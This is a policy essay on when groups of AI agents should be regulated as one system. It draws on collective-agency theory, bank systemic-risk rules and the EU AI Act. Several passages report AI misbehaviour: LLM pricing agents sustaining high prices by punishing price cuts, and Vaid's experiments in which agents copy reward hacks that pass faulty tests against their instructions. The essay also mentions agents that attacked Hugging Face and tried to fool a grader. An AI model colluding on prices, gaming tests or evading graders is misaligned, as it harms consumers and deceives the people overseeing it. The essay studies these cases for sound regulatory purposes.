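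Slowness is no longer much of an obstacle to coordination. The two patient agents in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment met the test for stable prices after about 195 rounds on average. The test requires 100 rounds of similar prices, so their prices had settled after about 95 rounds. That would take about three months if a shop changed its prices daily, or about four days if it changed them hourly.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Those were older algorithms, and language models have not been setting prices long enough to provide similar data. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

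None of these experiments had anywhere near 40 competitors, the number of companies in the freight market. But only two or three of those companies may compete on a given route, and high prices were easiest to sustain in groups of that size. A regulator looking for coordination should therefore test together the agents that compete on the same route, whichever models they run on, and leave out the developer's customers that don't compete there.

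## How to test whether a group of agents acts as one

Agents that punish each other's price cuts are coordinating, but they may not be a collective agent, a group that behaves like one actor with its own goals. The difference matters most when a regulator wants to stop a group. If the group has a goal, shutting down a few members may only lead the rest to pursue it another way. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for collective agency, and different groups would pass each one.

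### Why a crowd is not an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) sets three conditions for being an agent: having some representation of how things are, having goals for how they should be, and being able to act on one's surroundings in pursuit of those goals. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three. A company can meet them too, with sales forecasts, profit targets and staff who act on both. Its members can disagree about what it should do without making it less of an agent.

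A crowd fails the test. People leaving a stadium may form orderly streams that nobody planned, but the crowd has no beliefs or goals beyond those of the people in it. List reaches the same conclusion about workers on strike, who coordinate and may even share an intention but are still separate agents.

A group can also be more capable than its members without being an agent. In the interview *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List describes a 1990s study of multiple-choice exams in which Nicholas Miller invented a student who always gave the class's most common answer. The invented student scored much better than the real students' average. But the class wasn't pursuing anything together, because Miller combined the answers afterwards.

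List wants to recognise group agents partly to close "responsibility gaps", where a group does harm and no individual bears enough of the blame. Almost 200 people died when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, as corporate liability does. That works because a company has assets to lose, and in the interview List asks what the equivalent would be for AI. If one firm owns all the agents, a court can make the firm pay, so the argument for blaming the group is stronger when nobody can find an owner.

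The three conditions are hard to apply to AI agents because a group's beliefs and goals may not be written down anywhere, so a regulator will mostly have to judge by behaviour. According to List, if people can predict what a group will do by treating it as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one, but not proof.

### Predicting the group with a simpler model

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn that kind of prediction into a definition. They start with a detailed model of all the members and build a simpler one in which a single actor replaces several of them. Then they make a change in both models, such as altering the rewards. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of such changes and its single actor responds to them as something pursuing a goal would.

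In symbols, let $y$ be a change to the real group and $\omega(y)$ the matching change in the simpler model. Let $V$ be the detailed outcome, $\tau(V)$ the same outcome in the simpler model's terms, and $V^*$ the simpler model's own outcome. The simpler model is valid if

$$P_{\text{group}}\big(\tau(V)\,;\,y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*\,;\,\omega(y)\big)$$

for every change $y$ that it covers, including no change at all. Watching the group is therefore not enough, just as a record of steady high prices cannot show what would follow a price cut.

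The main example is actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction, while the critic tries to predict accurately. Together they behave as if they were trying to get the reward itself, although neither is trying to do so individually.

Suppose an audio app works this way. The actor chooses between playing music and playing a serial full of cliffhangers, and the reward is a listener who is still there an hour later. Music hooks 20% of listeners and the serial hooks 70%. Of the hooked listeners, 90% stay for the hour, compared with 10% of the others. An accurate critic predicts that the serial will keep

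$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$$

of listeners, and that music will keep 26%. The actor plays the serial.

Now the app starts charging heavy users, and the figures reverse. Only 10% of hooked listeners stay, while 90% of the others do. The critic learns this and predicts 34% retention for the serial and 74% for music, so the actor switches to music. A model of the pair as a single agent whose goal is to keep people listening predicts both choices. It also shows that the pair has an incentive to get people hooked whenever that keeps them listening, which an inspector could miss by checking the two parts separately.

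The example also shows two limits of the definition. First, the definition describes the behavior the agents settle into, so the simpler model gives the wrong answer until the critic has caught up. Second, the result depends on which changes the tester tries. If someone froze the critic's predictions, the actor would keep playing the serial while listeners left. The simpler model does not cover that change because it has no critic. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the choice of changes to the context, and in a legal dispute each side would argue for the changes that suit it.

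Two agents can share a goal without forming a collective agent. Suppose two warehouse agents can each use an old or a new labelling system. The warehouse earns $1 per parcel if both use the old one, $2 if both use the new one and nothing if they differ. Both agents want the warehouse to earn as much as possible. If both are using the old system, the warehouse would earn nothing if only one switched, so they may both keep using it. A single actor would choose the new system for both. The two agents would act as one only if each expected the other to follow its lead. A regulator therefore cannot infer that a firm's agents form a collective agent just because the firm gave them all the same instructions.

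Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the definition on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They changed what the citizens wanted, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether a model that treated each country as one actor could predict the new pollution levels. They compared the model's errors with those of a forecast that ignored the changes.

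| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
|---|---:|
| Payments make honest voting worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 95% lower |
| The country adopts the middle vote | 89% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9% higher |

The honest-voting result is mainly a check on the method, because those countries are mathematically guaranteed to behave like single actors. The middle-vote result is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Under random choice, each dictator pursues a clear goal, but the country's goal changes with every draw. The results are also a matter of degree, and the theory gives lawmakers no standard for how accurate the simpler model must be.

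The definition needs one more rule, because otherwise everything would be an agent. An actor that values all outcomes equally makes a best choice whatever it does. A brick can be described this way, and so can 1,000 unrelated shopping assistants. The description is never wrong, but only because it doesn't rule anything out. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count an agent as non-trivial only if it would respond differently to the same observations in at least two situations. The audio app passes because it switches from the serial to music when hooked listeners start leaving.

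This rule gives owners a possible defence. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member would keep the same policy however the rest of the system changed, as long as the simpler model keeps all the information the members act on. Such a proof could be useful in AI debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue against each other, because debate fails if they secretly work together. But the defence could also become a loophole, because a language model with fixed weights always gives the same probabilities for the same text. Its owner could say that its policy never changes, even though it behaves very differently after reading a new message. A law that used this definition would have to specify whether an agent's policy includes what it has read.

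### Information that only the whole group provides

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposes a statistical test that doesn't require a model of anyone's goals. The test measures synergy, which is information about a group's future that its members provide only when considered together. Synergy is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

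Suppose two delivery agents each choose the north or south depot every morning, with equal probability. In the afternoon they either hire a second van or don't. The rule they follow determines how much their morning choices reveal about whether they will hire the van.

| When do they hire a second van? | A's choice alone | B's choice alone | Both choices | Type of information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
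| When A and B chose different depots | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergy |
| When A chose north, and B always copies A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| When A chose north, and B chooses independently | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to A |

Under the rule in the top row, someone who knows only A's choice can do no better than guess about the van, and the same goes for B. Someone who knows both choices is always right. In general, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two agents' actions and $Y$ is what happens next, the total information is

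$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergy}$$

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more variables. Researchers can instead test all the pairs, or use a rougher score for the whole group. The score takes how well the group's present total $V_t$ predicts its next total $V_{t+1}$, and subtracts how well each of the $n$ members predicts it alone:

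$$\text{score} = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

A positive score is a sign of synergy, which measures how far members complement each other. But agents can also act as one by duplicating each other. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent all switch together between the two depots every day. The group's choice today gives 1 bit of information about its choice tomorrow, and so does each copy's, so the score is 1 − 1,000 = −999. A law that treated agents as one system only if they showed synergy would therefore exclude this fleet, which most people would call the clearest case of acting as one.

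Riedl tried the test on a guessing game. Each of ten GPT-4.1 agents picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 127 and all ten reason identically, they might each guess 25, then 12, then 18, but their total will always be a multiple of ten, so they cannot win unless some of them guess differently from the rest.

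Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In some groups, agents got only the rules and advice to keep halving the range. In others, each agent also got a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the rest, each agent got a persona and instructions to think about what the other agents might guess. Personas led to steadier differences between agents, with some consistently guessing higher than others. The guesses of three agents at a time reliably predicted how far off the group would be in the next round only when agents were told to think about each other.

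When pooled, the groups in all three conditions showed synergy, but the test was poor at judging any one group. On the whole-group score, about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, when about 5% should pass by chance. About 32% passed the test of pairs. The groups told to think about each other passed it least often, at 18%, although other measures suggested that they were the best coordinated. When Riedl sorted guesses into three sizes instead of two and used a stricter comparison, theirs was the only condition to show synergy. In court, two experts using defensible methods could reach opposite conclusions from the same logs.

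Synergy also did not guarantee success. Groups won about equally often in all three conditions, and they did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, meaning that members complemented each other while working toward the same target.

### When cheating spreads

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents pick up cheating from each other. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The experiments used 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. More than 16,000 of them ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

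The agents got programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Their instructions were to report any problem they could not solve and never to write code just to satisfy a test. Of the gpt-5.6-luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, and 94% of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too.

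The comparison between 7% and 94% exaggerates the influence of teammates, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence but no cheat was visible, 44% cheated, and showing one accepted cheat raised this to 96%. The increase was larger for GPT-4.1, from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

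To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could arise because some problems were easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. But in the smaller experiments Vaid changed only what agents saw, and the results leave little doubt that agents copy.

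The habit did not last in the networks. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% compared with 32%.

### Is contagion the same as acting as one?

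Cheating can spread through a group of agents even when the group has no goal of its own. Each of Vaid's agents was trying to get its own code accepted. The experiment automatically showed each agent's code to its neighbours, so no agent had to decide to pass the cheat on.

Much of the effect did not require a teammate. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. The agents seem to have inferred from the record that the method worked and that they were allowed to use it. Marking the cheat as rejected weakened the inference that it was allowed, but agents could still see the method. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

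Copying adds redundancy rather than synergy by Riedl's measure. Under the causal definition, the group would count as one agent if a model with one actor predicted the spread better than a model of infection. A simple test would be to cut the links around the first cheater. An infection would stop there, but a collective agent whose goal was for everyone to pass would look for another route. Vaid did not try this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to a collective agent, since they recruited others and took over the work of missing members.

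Contagion is still a form of coordination, so it justifies testing agents together. Vaid recommends that safety tests let agents see each other's graded work. But contagion doesn't justify holding one owner responsible for another's agents. Each agent had its own instructions not to cheat, and an owner whose agent copies cheating by someone else's agent should be responsible for the agent they own.

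A regulator could also stop contagion without shutting the agents down. When the record was updated to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled, but 82% did if the record already showed that it had been accepted. Deleting the cheat from the record might work even better, though Vaid leaves that for future research.

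### Could a law use these tests?

A lawmaker would want a test that firms cannot easily evade and that a regulator can run before anyone gets hurt, using data it can get.

| Test | What the regulator needs | Can it work before harm? | An easy way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List's three conditions | Evidence of what the group knows and aims at | Sometimes, from the group's design | Avoid writing down any shared plan |
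| Prediction by a simpler model | Working copies of the agents and their surroundings | Yes, in a simulation | Keep changing which agent decides |
| Synergy | Matching logs of every agent's actions over many rounds | Only after the group has run for a while | Make the agents identical |
| Exposure to a planted cheat | Copies of the agents and a shared record | Yes | Train the agents on that particular test |

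The causal definition is the best guide to how a group will respond to an order, but it is also the most expensive to test. The voting study used 1,000 simulated changes to train its model and 500 to check it, which took a few minutes on a laptop. With real AI agents, each change means running the whole group again. If one run cost $200, 1,500 runs would cost $300,000. A regulator could afford that for a handful of powerful systems, and could try a few well-chosen changes on the rest.

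Logs are easier to analyse but difficult to collect when the agents belong to several companies. The synergy test would also raise too many false alarms if a regulator used it widely. At the 5% significance level, screening 10,000 groups that have no synergy would flag about 500 of them. That might be tolerable if the only consequence were a joint safety test, but not if the regulator shut the groups down. A well-run team of medical agents should also have plenty of synergy, so synergy is not a sign of danger.

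Owners could evade the causal test by adding randomness. A firm with ten agents could pick one at random every hour to direct the other nine. As with the random dictators, a model with one fixed goal would predict the group badly, even though the group follows a single leader at any moment. This would not help the firm much if the law also grouped agents by common control, because the firm would still own all ten. The tactic is a bigger problem when the agents have different owners.

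Agents might also evade a test without their owners' help. Those in the Hugging Face attack spent days trying to fool a grader they only expected to exist, so a regulator should assume that some agents would act independently whenever they suspected a test. Varying the tests and comparing the results with records from normal use would make evasion harder but not impossible.

Regulators should not use any of these tests to decide whether to count agents together against a limit, since agents that ignore each other can jointly exceed it as easily as a collective agent can. A firm also should not escape liability by showing that its agents had a goal of their own, since it chose to run them.

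For joint safety testing, a lawmaker can ask whether changing what one agent does changes what the others do. This question is easier because it can be answered without working out what the group wants. Vaid's experiments show whether this happens with cheating, and the forced price cut shows whether it happens with pricing.

The most useful test for deciding which agents a stop order should cover would be to switch off one agent in a copy of the system and watch the rest. If the stopped agent's work stays undone, an order against a few agents may be enough. If the others reassign the work or start a replacement, the order has to cover the whole group.

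## Size and connection as the test: systemic banks and insurers

Switching off one agent in a copy of a system shows whether the others will take over its work, but not how much harm it would do to other people if all the agents failed at once. The 40 freight companies that rent one model have different owners, and their agents may never adjust to each other, yet a fault in the model could stop deliveries across a region. Bank regulators have faced a similar problem since the 2008 financial crisis. They measure how large a firm is and how much others depend on it.

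### Why sound banks can fail together

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at some firms will spread until the financial system can no longer perform basic functions such as lending and making payments. Before 2008, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound by itself and paid less attention to what happens when many sound banks protect themselves in the same way.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets and €5 billion of shareholders' money, and has to keep that ratio at 5%. If it loses €1 billion, the remaining €4 billion can support only €80 billion of assets, so it sells €19 billion of the €99 billion it has left. That is prudent for one bank, but if twenty similar banks sell the same assets in the same week and prices fall by 2%, each loses nearly €2 billion more, about half of the remaining €4 billion of shareholders' money.

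Losses also spread between firms through contracts. The insurer AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on a huge quantity of mortgage investments. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, largely because its failure would have hurt so many of those firms. But if lenders expect the government to rescue a big firm, they lend to it too cheaply and it takes more risk.

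### How the Basel score works

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international banking standards. Its method for finding global systemically important banks, in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, scores each bank in five equally weighted categories. Twelve of the thirteen indicators sit in groups of two to four within a category, and size has just one. A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for a worldwide sample, which includes the 75 largest banks, multiplied by 10,000:

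$$\text{score} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{the bank's amount}}{\text{the sample's total}}$$

A bank with 2% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 200 for size. Here is an invented bank:

| Category | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Size | Total exposures | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities issued | 150 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and trading | 100 |
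| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities held for trading or sale | 120 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 90 |
| **Average** | | **132** |

The cut-off is 130, so the bank is on the list. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a bank that scores 130 to 229 needs extra shareholders' capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €800 billion, the bank needs another €8 billion. The surcharge rises with each further 100 points, to 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and finally 3.5%.

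Our invented bank could get off the list by cutting 13 points from any one category, since its average would then round to 129. Based on the Committee's totals for the end of 2024, that would mean cutting its size by about €146 billion of total exposures, or selling only about €3 billion of hard-to-value assets, because all the banks in the sample together hold just €756 billion of them. Supervisors can use their judgement to keep such a bank on the list, but the Committee expects them to override the scores only rarely.

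A firm that nobody could replace can also have a low average score. Imagine a bank that handled every payment in the sample and did nothing else. It would score 3,333 for substitutability, but the Committee caps that category at 500, so the bank's overall score would be 100, too low to make the list. Without the cap it would score 667, above every existing step. The Committee added the cap because the category had a larger effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting and safekeeping.

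By design, the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a cautious large bank can get the same score as a reckless one. The method also applies to the whole corporate group, so a bank cannot lower its score by moving business into a subsidiary.

The 2026 list of global systemically important banks, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank on the fourth step, and the fifth is empty, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. ICBC, the world's largest bank by assets, is one step below JPMorgan. BNP Paribas moved up a step and MUFG moved down one. Complexity changed the scores more than any other category.

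Because the scores are shares, they cannot show whether the whole system is becoming more dangerous. The sample's total exposures rose by 69% between 2013 and 2024, but if every bank had grown at that rate, no score would have changed. With fixed thresholds, growth and inflation push more firms above the cutoff. US regulators use fixed coefficients in one of their methods, and a March 2026 proposal on GovInfo would adjust them every year. A rule for AI agents would also need some fixed measure, because if every company's use of agents rose tenfold, their shares would stay the same.

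### MetLife and the companies that are not banks

In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, can designate a non-bank financial company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. As FSOC explains in the Federal Register (2026), it can do so if the company's serious distress, or its size, connections or mix of activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires the approval of two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council.

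FSOC designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and the life insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down its designation. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that she called the process "fatally flawed", partly because FSOC had ignored its own guidelines and never analysed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress.

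FSOC had also added up other firms' exposures to MetLife without projecting their losses, according to a case summary from Midpage, a legal research service. Exposures can be much larger than losses. A bank that has lent an insurer $1 billion against $900 million of collateral has an exposure of $1 billion, but it would lose only about $100 million if the insurer failed and the collateral kept its value.

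Collyer's other objection was that FSOC had not considered what designation would cost MetLife. FSOC had argued that this cost was irrelevant to whether MetLife's distress could threaten the financial system. According to the law firm Dechert, she answered that without knowing the cost, FSOC could not tell whether designation did more harm than good.

The objections about losses and costs are convincing. The objection about vulnerability was legally fair, because FSOC had promised to consider vulnerability, but it is weaker as a policy argument. Several firms that collapsed in 2008 had looked healthy not long before, so a regulator that waits for signs of weakness may act too late.

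The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018. By the end of that year FSOC had released the other three companies, and it has not designated another since. It has, however, changed its mind twice about how it would do so, and in March 2026 it proposed to change it again:

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to deal with activities before designating a company? | Yes | Not required | Yes |
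| Weigh costs against benefits? | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress? | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| What counts as a threat? | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the proposed cost-benefit test is consistent with the MetLife ruling. The proposal is more cautious about likelihood than the ruling might suggest, because FSOC accepts that failures are hard to predict. FSOC would not have to find that distress is reasonably likely, and would assess its likelihood only to judge a designation's benefits.

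American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked the Treasury Secretary to repeal the 2023 guidance. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, three advocacy groups oppose the change because it would make risky firms harder to designate. They are surely right, though FSOC designated no firms under the looser guidance either.

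FSOC was still working on a final version in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes at the September meeting only on the council's budget and the July minutes. The 2023 guidance therefore still seems to apply in late 2026, although no non-banks are currently designated.

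### Regulate the company or the activity?

FSOC argues for starting with activities because a rule for one company can give an advantage to competitors doing the same thing. If six insurers sell a risky product and FSOC designates the largest, customers may move to the other five. Existing regulators also tend to know more about the products than FSOC does.

But a rule about activities needs a regulator with the power to impose it, and FSOC can only recommend such rules to other agencies. Under the 2026 proposal, it could also ask an agency to state in writing, by a deadline, what it plans to do.

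Activities can also be more dangerous in combination. AIG sold protection against mortgage losses. It also lent out bonds owned by its insurance companies and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage securities. Both businesses lost money when mortgages went bad. Two regulators that each oversaw one activity could easily have missed this shared risk, while a supervisor of the whole company had a better chance of noticing it. The same problem arises when agents combine their permissions.

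By law, FSOC can designate only companies whose business is mainly financial, so it could not designate an AI developer even if every bank in the country relied on its model.

### Systemic as part of a herd

A group of small firms can be as dangerous as one large firm if they all do the same thing. In a 2009 report on financial regulation, Markus Brunnermeier and four co-authors described such firms as "systemic as part of a herd". The twenty banks that sold the same assets in the same week were a herd, though none of them had to be large, lend to the others or even know about them.

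In 2008, Brunnermeier and Tobias Adrian had proposed a measure, CoVaR, that can pick up a herd. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm or a system exceeds only in some small share of periods, say 5%. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system when one particular firm is in trouble. Adrian and Brunnermeier then compare it with the system's VaR when that firm is in its usual state:

$$\Delta\text{CoVaR}_i = \text{VaR}(\text{system} \mid i \text{ in distress}) - \text{VaR}(\text{system} \mid i \text{ as usual})$$

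Suppose that when a large bank is performing as usual, the financial system's losses exceed 3% of its value only 5% of the time. When the bank is in distress, losses exceed 10% of the system's value 5% of the time. The difference, 7 percentage points, is the bank's ΔCoVaR.

If the bank were split into ten identical banks, each with a tenth of every asset and every debt, all ten would lose the same percentage on the same days. Whenever one was in distress, the other nine would be too, and the system would be in as much trouble as when the large bank was in distress. Each small bank would therefore have the same ΔCoVaR as the large one, 7 points. This result, called the clone property, holds whenever a large institution is split into identical small ones.

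The Basel score lacks this property. If the large bank had scored 600, each of the ten would score about 60 under separate owners, and none would be on the list. The surcharge would no longer apply, even though the same losses would still occur on the same day.

The clone property holds only when losses are measured as percentages. Adrian and Brunnermeier also give a dollar version, which multiplies the result by the firm's size, so each clone gets a tenth of the original amount. That version is better for dividing up a tax, because the ten shares add up to the right total. It would be a bad basis for a cut-off, because ten clones could all fall below a threshold that the original bank exceeded.

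A firm can also have a high ΔCoVaR without causing other firms' distress. A tiny bank that owns the same assets as everyone else will be in distress when they are, so it will score highly even if its own collapse would hurt nobody. The measure is therefore useful for finding groups of firms that tend to get into distress together, but a high score doesn't justify blaming any one of them.

### A thousand copies of one model

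Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent built on the same model to pay their invoices, and each agent breaks down on 1% of days. The effect on the economy depends on whether the agents break down on the same days.

| Cause of the breakdowns | Chance that a given agent fails today | Other agents expected to fail if it does |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each company's own setup | 1% | 10 |
| Half from company setups, half from the shared model | 1% | about 500 |
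| The shared model | 1% | 999 |

A tester who examined one agent would find the same failure rate in all three cases. Ten companies paying late is a nuisance, but if all 1,000 pay late, some of their suppliers may be unable to pay their own staff.

In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi warns that tests of single agents can miss what agents do collectively, and that supervisors may have to assess the systemic risk from their interactions. He also suggests that a system spread over many agents is more robust, because when one fails, others can compensate. That is true if the agents are different enough, but when 1,000 copies share a fault, the agents that should compensate fail too. This can happen without the copies interacting, so a regulator who looked only for messages between agents would miss it.

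Adrian and Brunnermeier could estimate CoVaR from decades of share prices, but nobody has decades of records for a model that its developer may replace within a year. A regulator would have to create the stressful conditions by giving the same unusual inputs to copies from, say, 50 of the companies and counting how many fail together. An invoice in an unfamiliar currency might cause three of them to fail, or all 50. Running the same inputs through agents built on other models would show whether changing the model makes any difference.

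If the copies do fail together, the regulator has good reason to require a joint safety assessment and a single incident report from the developer. But the shops whose assistants all ordered gloves on the same cold morning were also a herd, and the regulator has no more reason to treat the 1,000 companies as a single system for other purposes than it had to treat those shops as one.

The clone property is also a useful check on any proposed rule for agents. If splitting one operator into ten identical ones would remove a duty without reducing the risk, firms will split. A limit on how many computers each agent may probe fails this check.

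### Which bank indicators would work for agents

Most of the Basel categories have a rough counterpart, but some of the obvious choices are poor ones.

| What the regulator wants to know | A reasonable measure for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How much would stop? | Share of payments, deliveries or other work that agents on one model handle | Companies may not know which model a supplier uses |
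| How far would a fault spread? | Number of firms that share the model, its tools or its instructions | Copies with different instructions may fail differently |
| Could users switch? | Hours needed to move to a different model, measured in a drill | The second model may share the fault |
| Could the fault reach something vital? | Access to payment systems, power grids or emergency services | Agents can gain access through each other |

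The number of agents is the worst of the obvious measures of size. One agent that quotes 500 freight prices a day does the same work as 500 agents that quote one each, and a company can switch between these setups in an afternoon. Training compute, which EU law uses as a threshold for models, is harder to manipulate but doesn't measure how many people depend on the model.

Unlike the Basel Committee, a regulator should also not average the measures. A model with a tiny share of every market could still be the only one that a country's ambulance services use to send out crews. Like the bank that handled all the payments, it might have an average score below the cut-off. A high score for access to vital services should be enough on its own to meet the test.

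Banks and AI developers need different remedies. A capital surcharge works for banks because they fail by losing money, and shareholders' money can absorb the loss. Extra capital would help an AI developer pay compensation, but it would not keep ambulance dispatch running when a model fails. A closer equivalent is spare capacity, such as a second model that users have practised switching to, or enough staff to do the urgent work by hand.

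Banks also change slowly enough for regulators to list them annually. The November 2026 list uses figures from the end of 2025, and a bank rarely changes radically in eleven months. Agents can multiply in minutes, so a list of important agents would be out of date before publication. The list should instead name developers and the services that depend on them.

Bank supervisors collect the same figures from each bank, but no authority collects comparable figures on agents. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can measure how much its customers use it, but nobody can do that for a model that people have downloaded. Nobody can halt every downloaded copy either, the way an exchange can halt trading.

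One advantage agents have over banks is that a developer can repair a hosted model everywhere in an hour, while a bank that has lost its capital may need years to rebuild it. The same speed makes a bad update more dangerous. Sending each update to a small share of customers first would keep most of the benefit of fast repair, and agents would run different versions for a day or two while the developer watched for faults.

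When many vital services use a hosted model, regulating the developer makes sense because the developer can see how the model is used, test it and repair it. This fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for rules on large developers. Downloaded models need a rule about the activity instead. A country could require every ambulance service that uses agents to keep a tested backup on a different model, regardless of who made its main one. It would still have to check which backups the services chose, because if they all chose the same one, they would all switch to it at the same time.

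## How the EU AI Act draws the boundary of a system

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates only a few kinds of agent because of the job they do, including those that decide which ambulance to send. It also contains the closest thing to a working rule for treating several agents as one system. The rule is narrow and depends on what somebody intended the agents to do together.

### Systems and models

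The Act regulates general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many different tasks. An AI system is a working product, often built around such a model, with an interface, instructions and tools. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves both a regulated model and a regulated system, with separate duties for each.

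The Act's duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a model or system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use a system professionally. If an ambulance service buys a dispatch agent, the service is the deployer, the company that built the agent is the system's provider, and the developer of the underlying model is the model's provider.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, none of which concerns where one system ends and the next begins. A system can have many hardware and software components. That description fits both a single agent and an orchestrator with 1,000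 agents. Read literally, it also fits two companies' agents that happen to exchange messages.

In practice, the boundary depends mostly on the "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This is separate from the system's objectives, which are the goals it works towards. The European Commission accepts that objectives can be implicit and can arise from the system's interaction with its surroundings. The intended purpose of OpenAI's agents was to take a security test, but they developed the objective of fooling a grader. Most of the Act's duties depend on the intended purpose, so a group of agents does not legally become one system by developing its own goal.

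The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. Others have an intended purpose on a fixed list covering eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

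### One firm, one customer or nobody in charge

Suppose a recruitment company sells a product made of four agents. One extracts qualifications from CVs, another scores the candidates, an orchestrator ranks them, and the last books interview rooms. Under its May 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission would count the four agents together as one high-risk system because their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The draft expressly includes agents whose "linked actions" together serve a high-risk purpose, and is meant to stop companies from escaping the rules by splitting a product into modules.

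The agent that reads CVs might be exempt on its own because its work is preparatory. But it determines what information the scoring agent receives, so it belongs to the combined system. The room-booking agent can stay outside that system if it is separable and has no influence on who gets the job.

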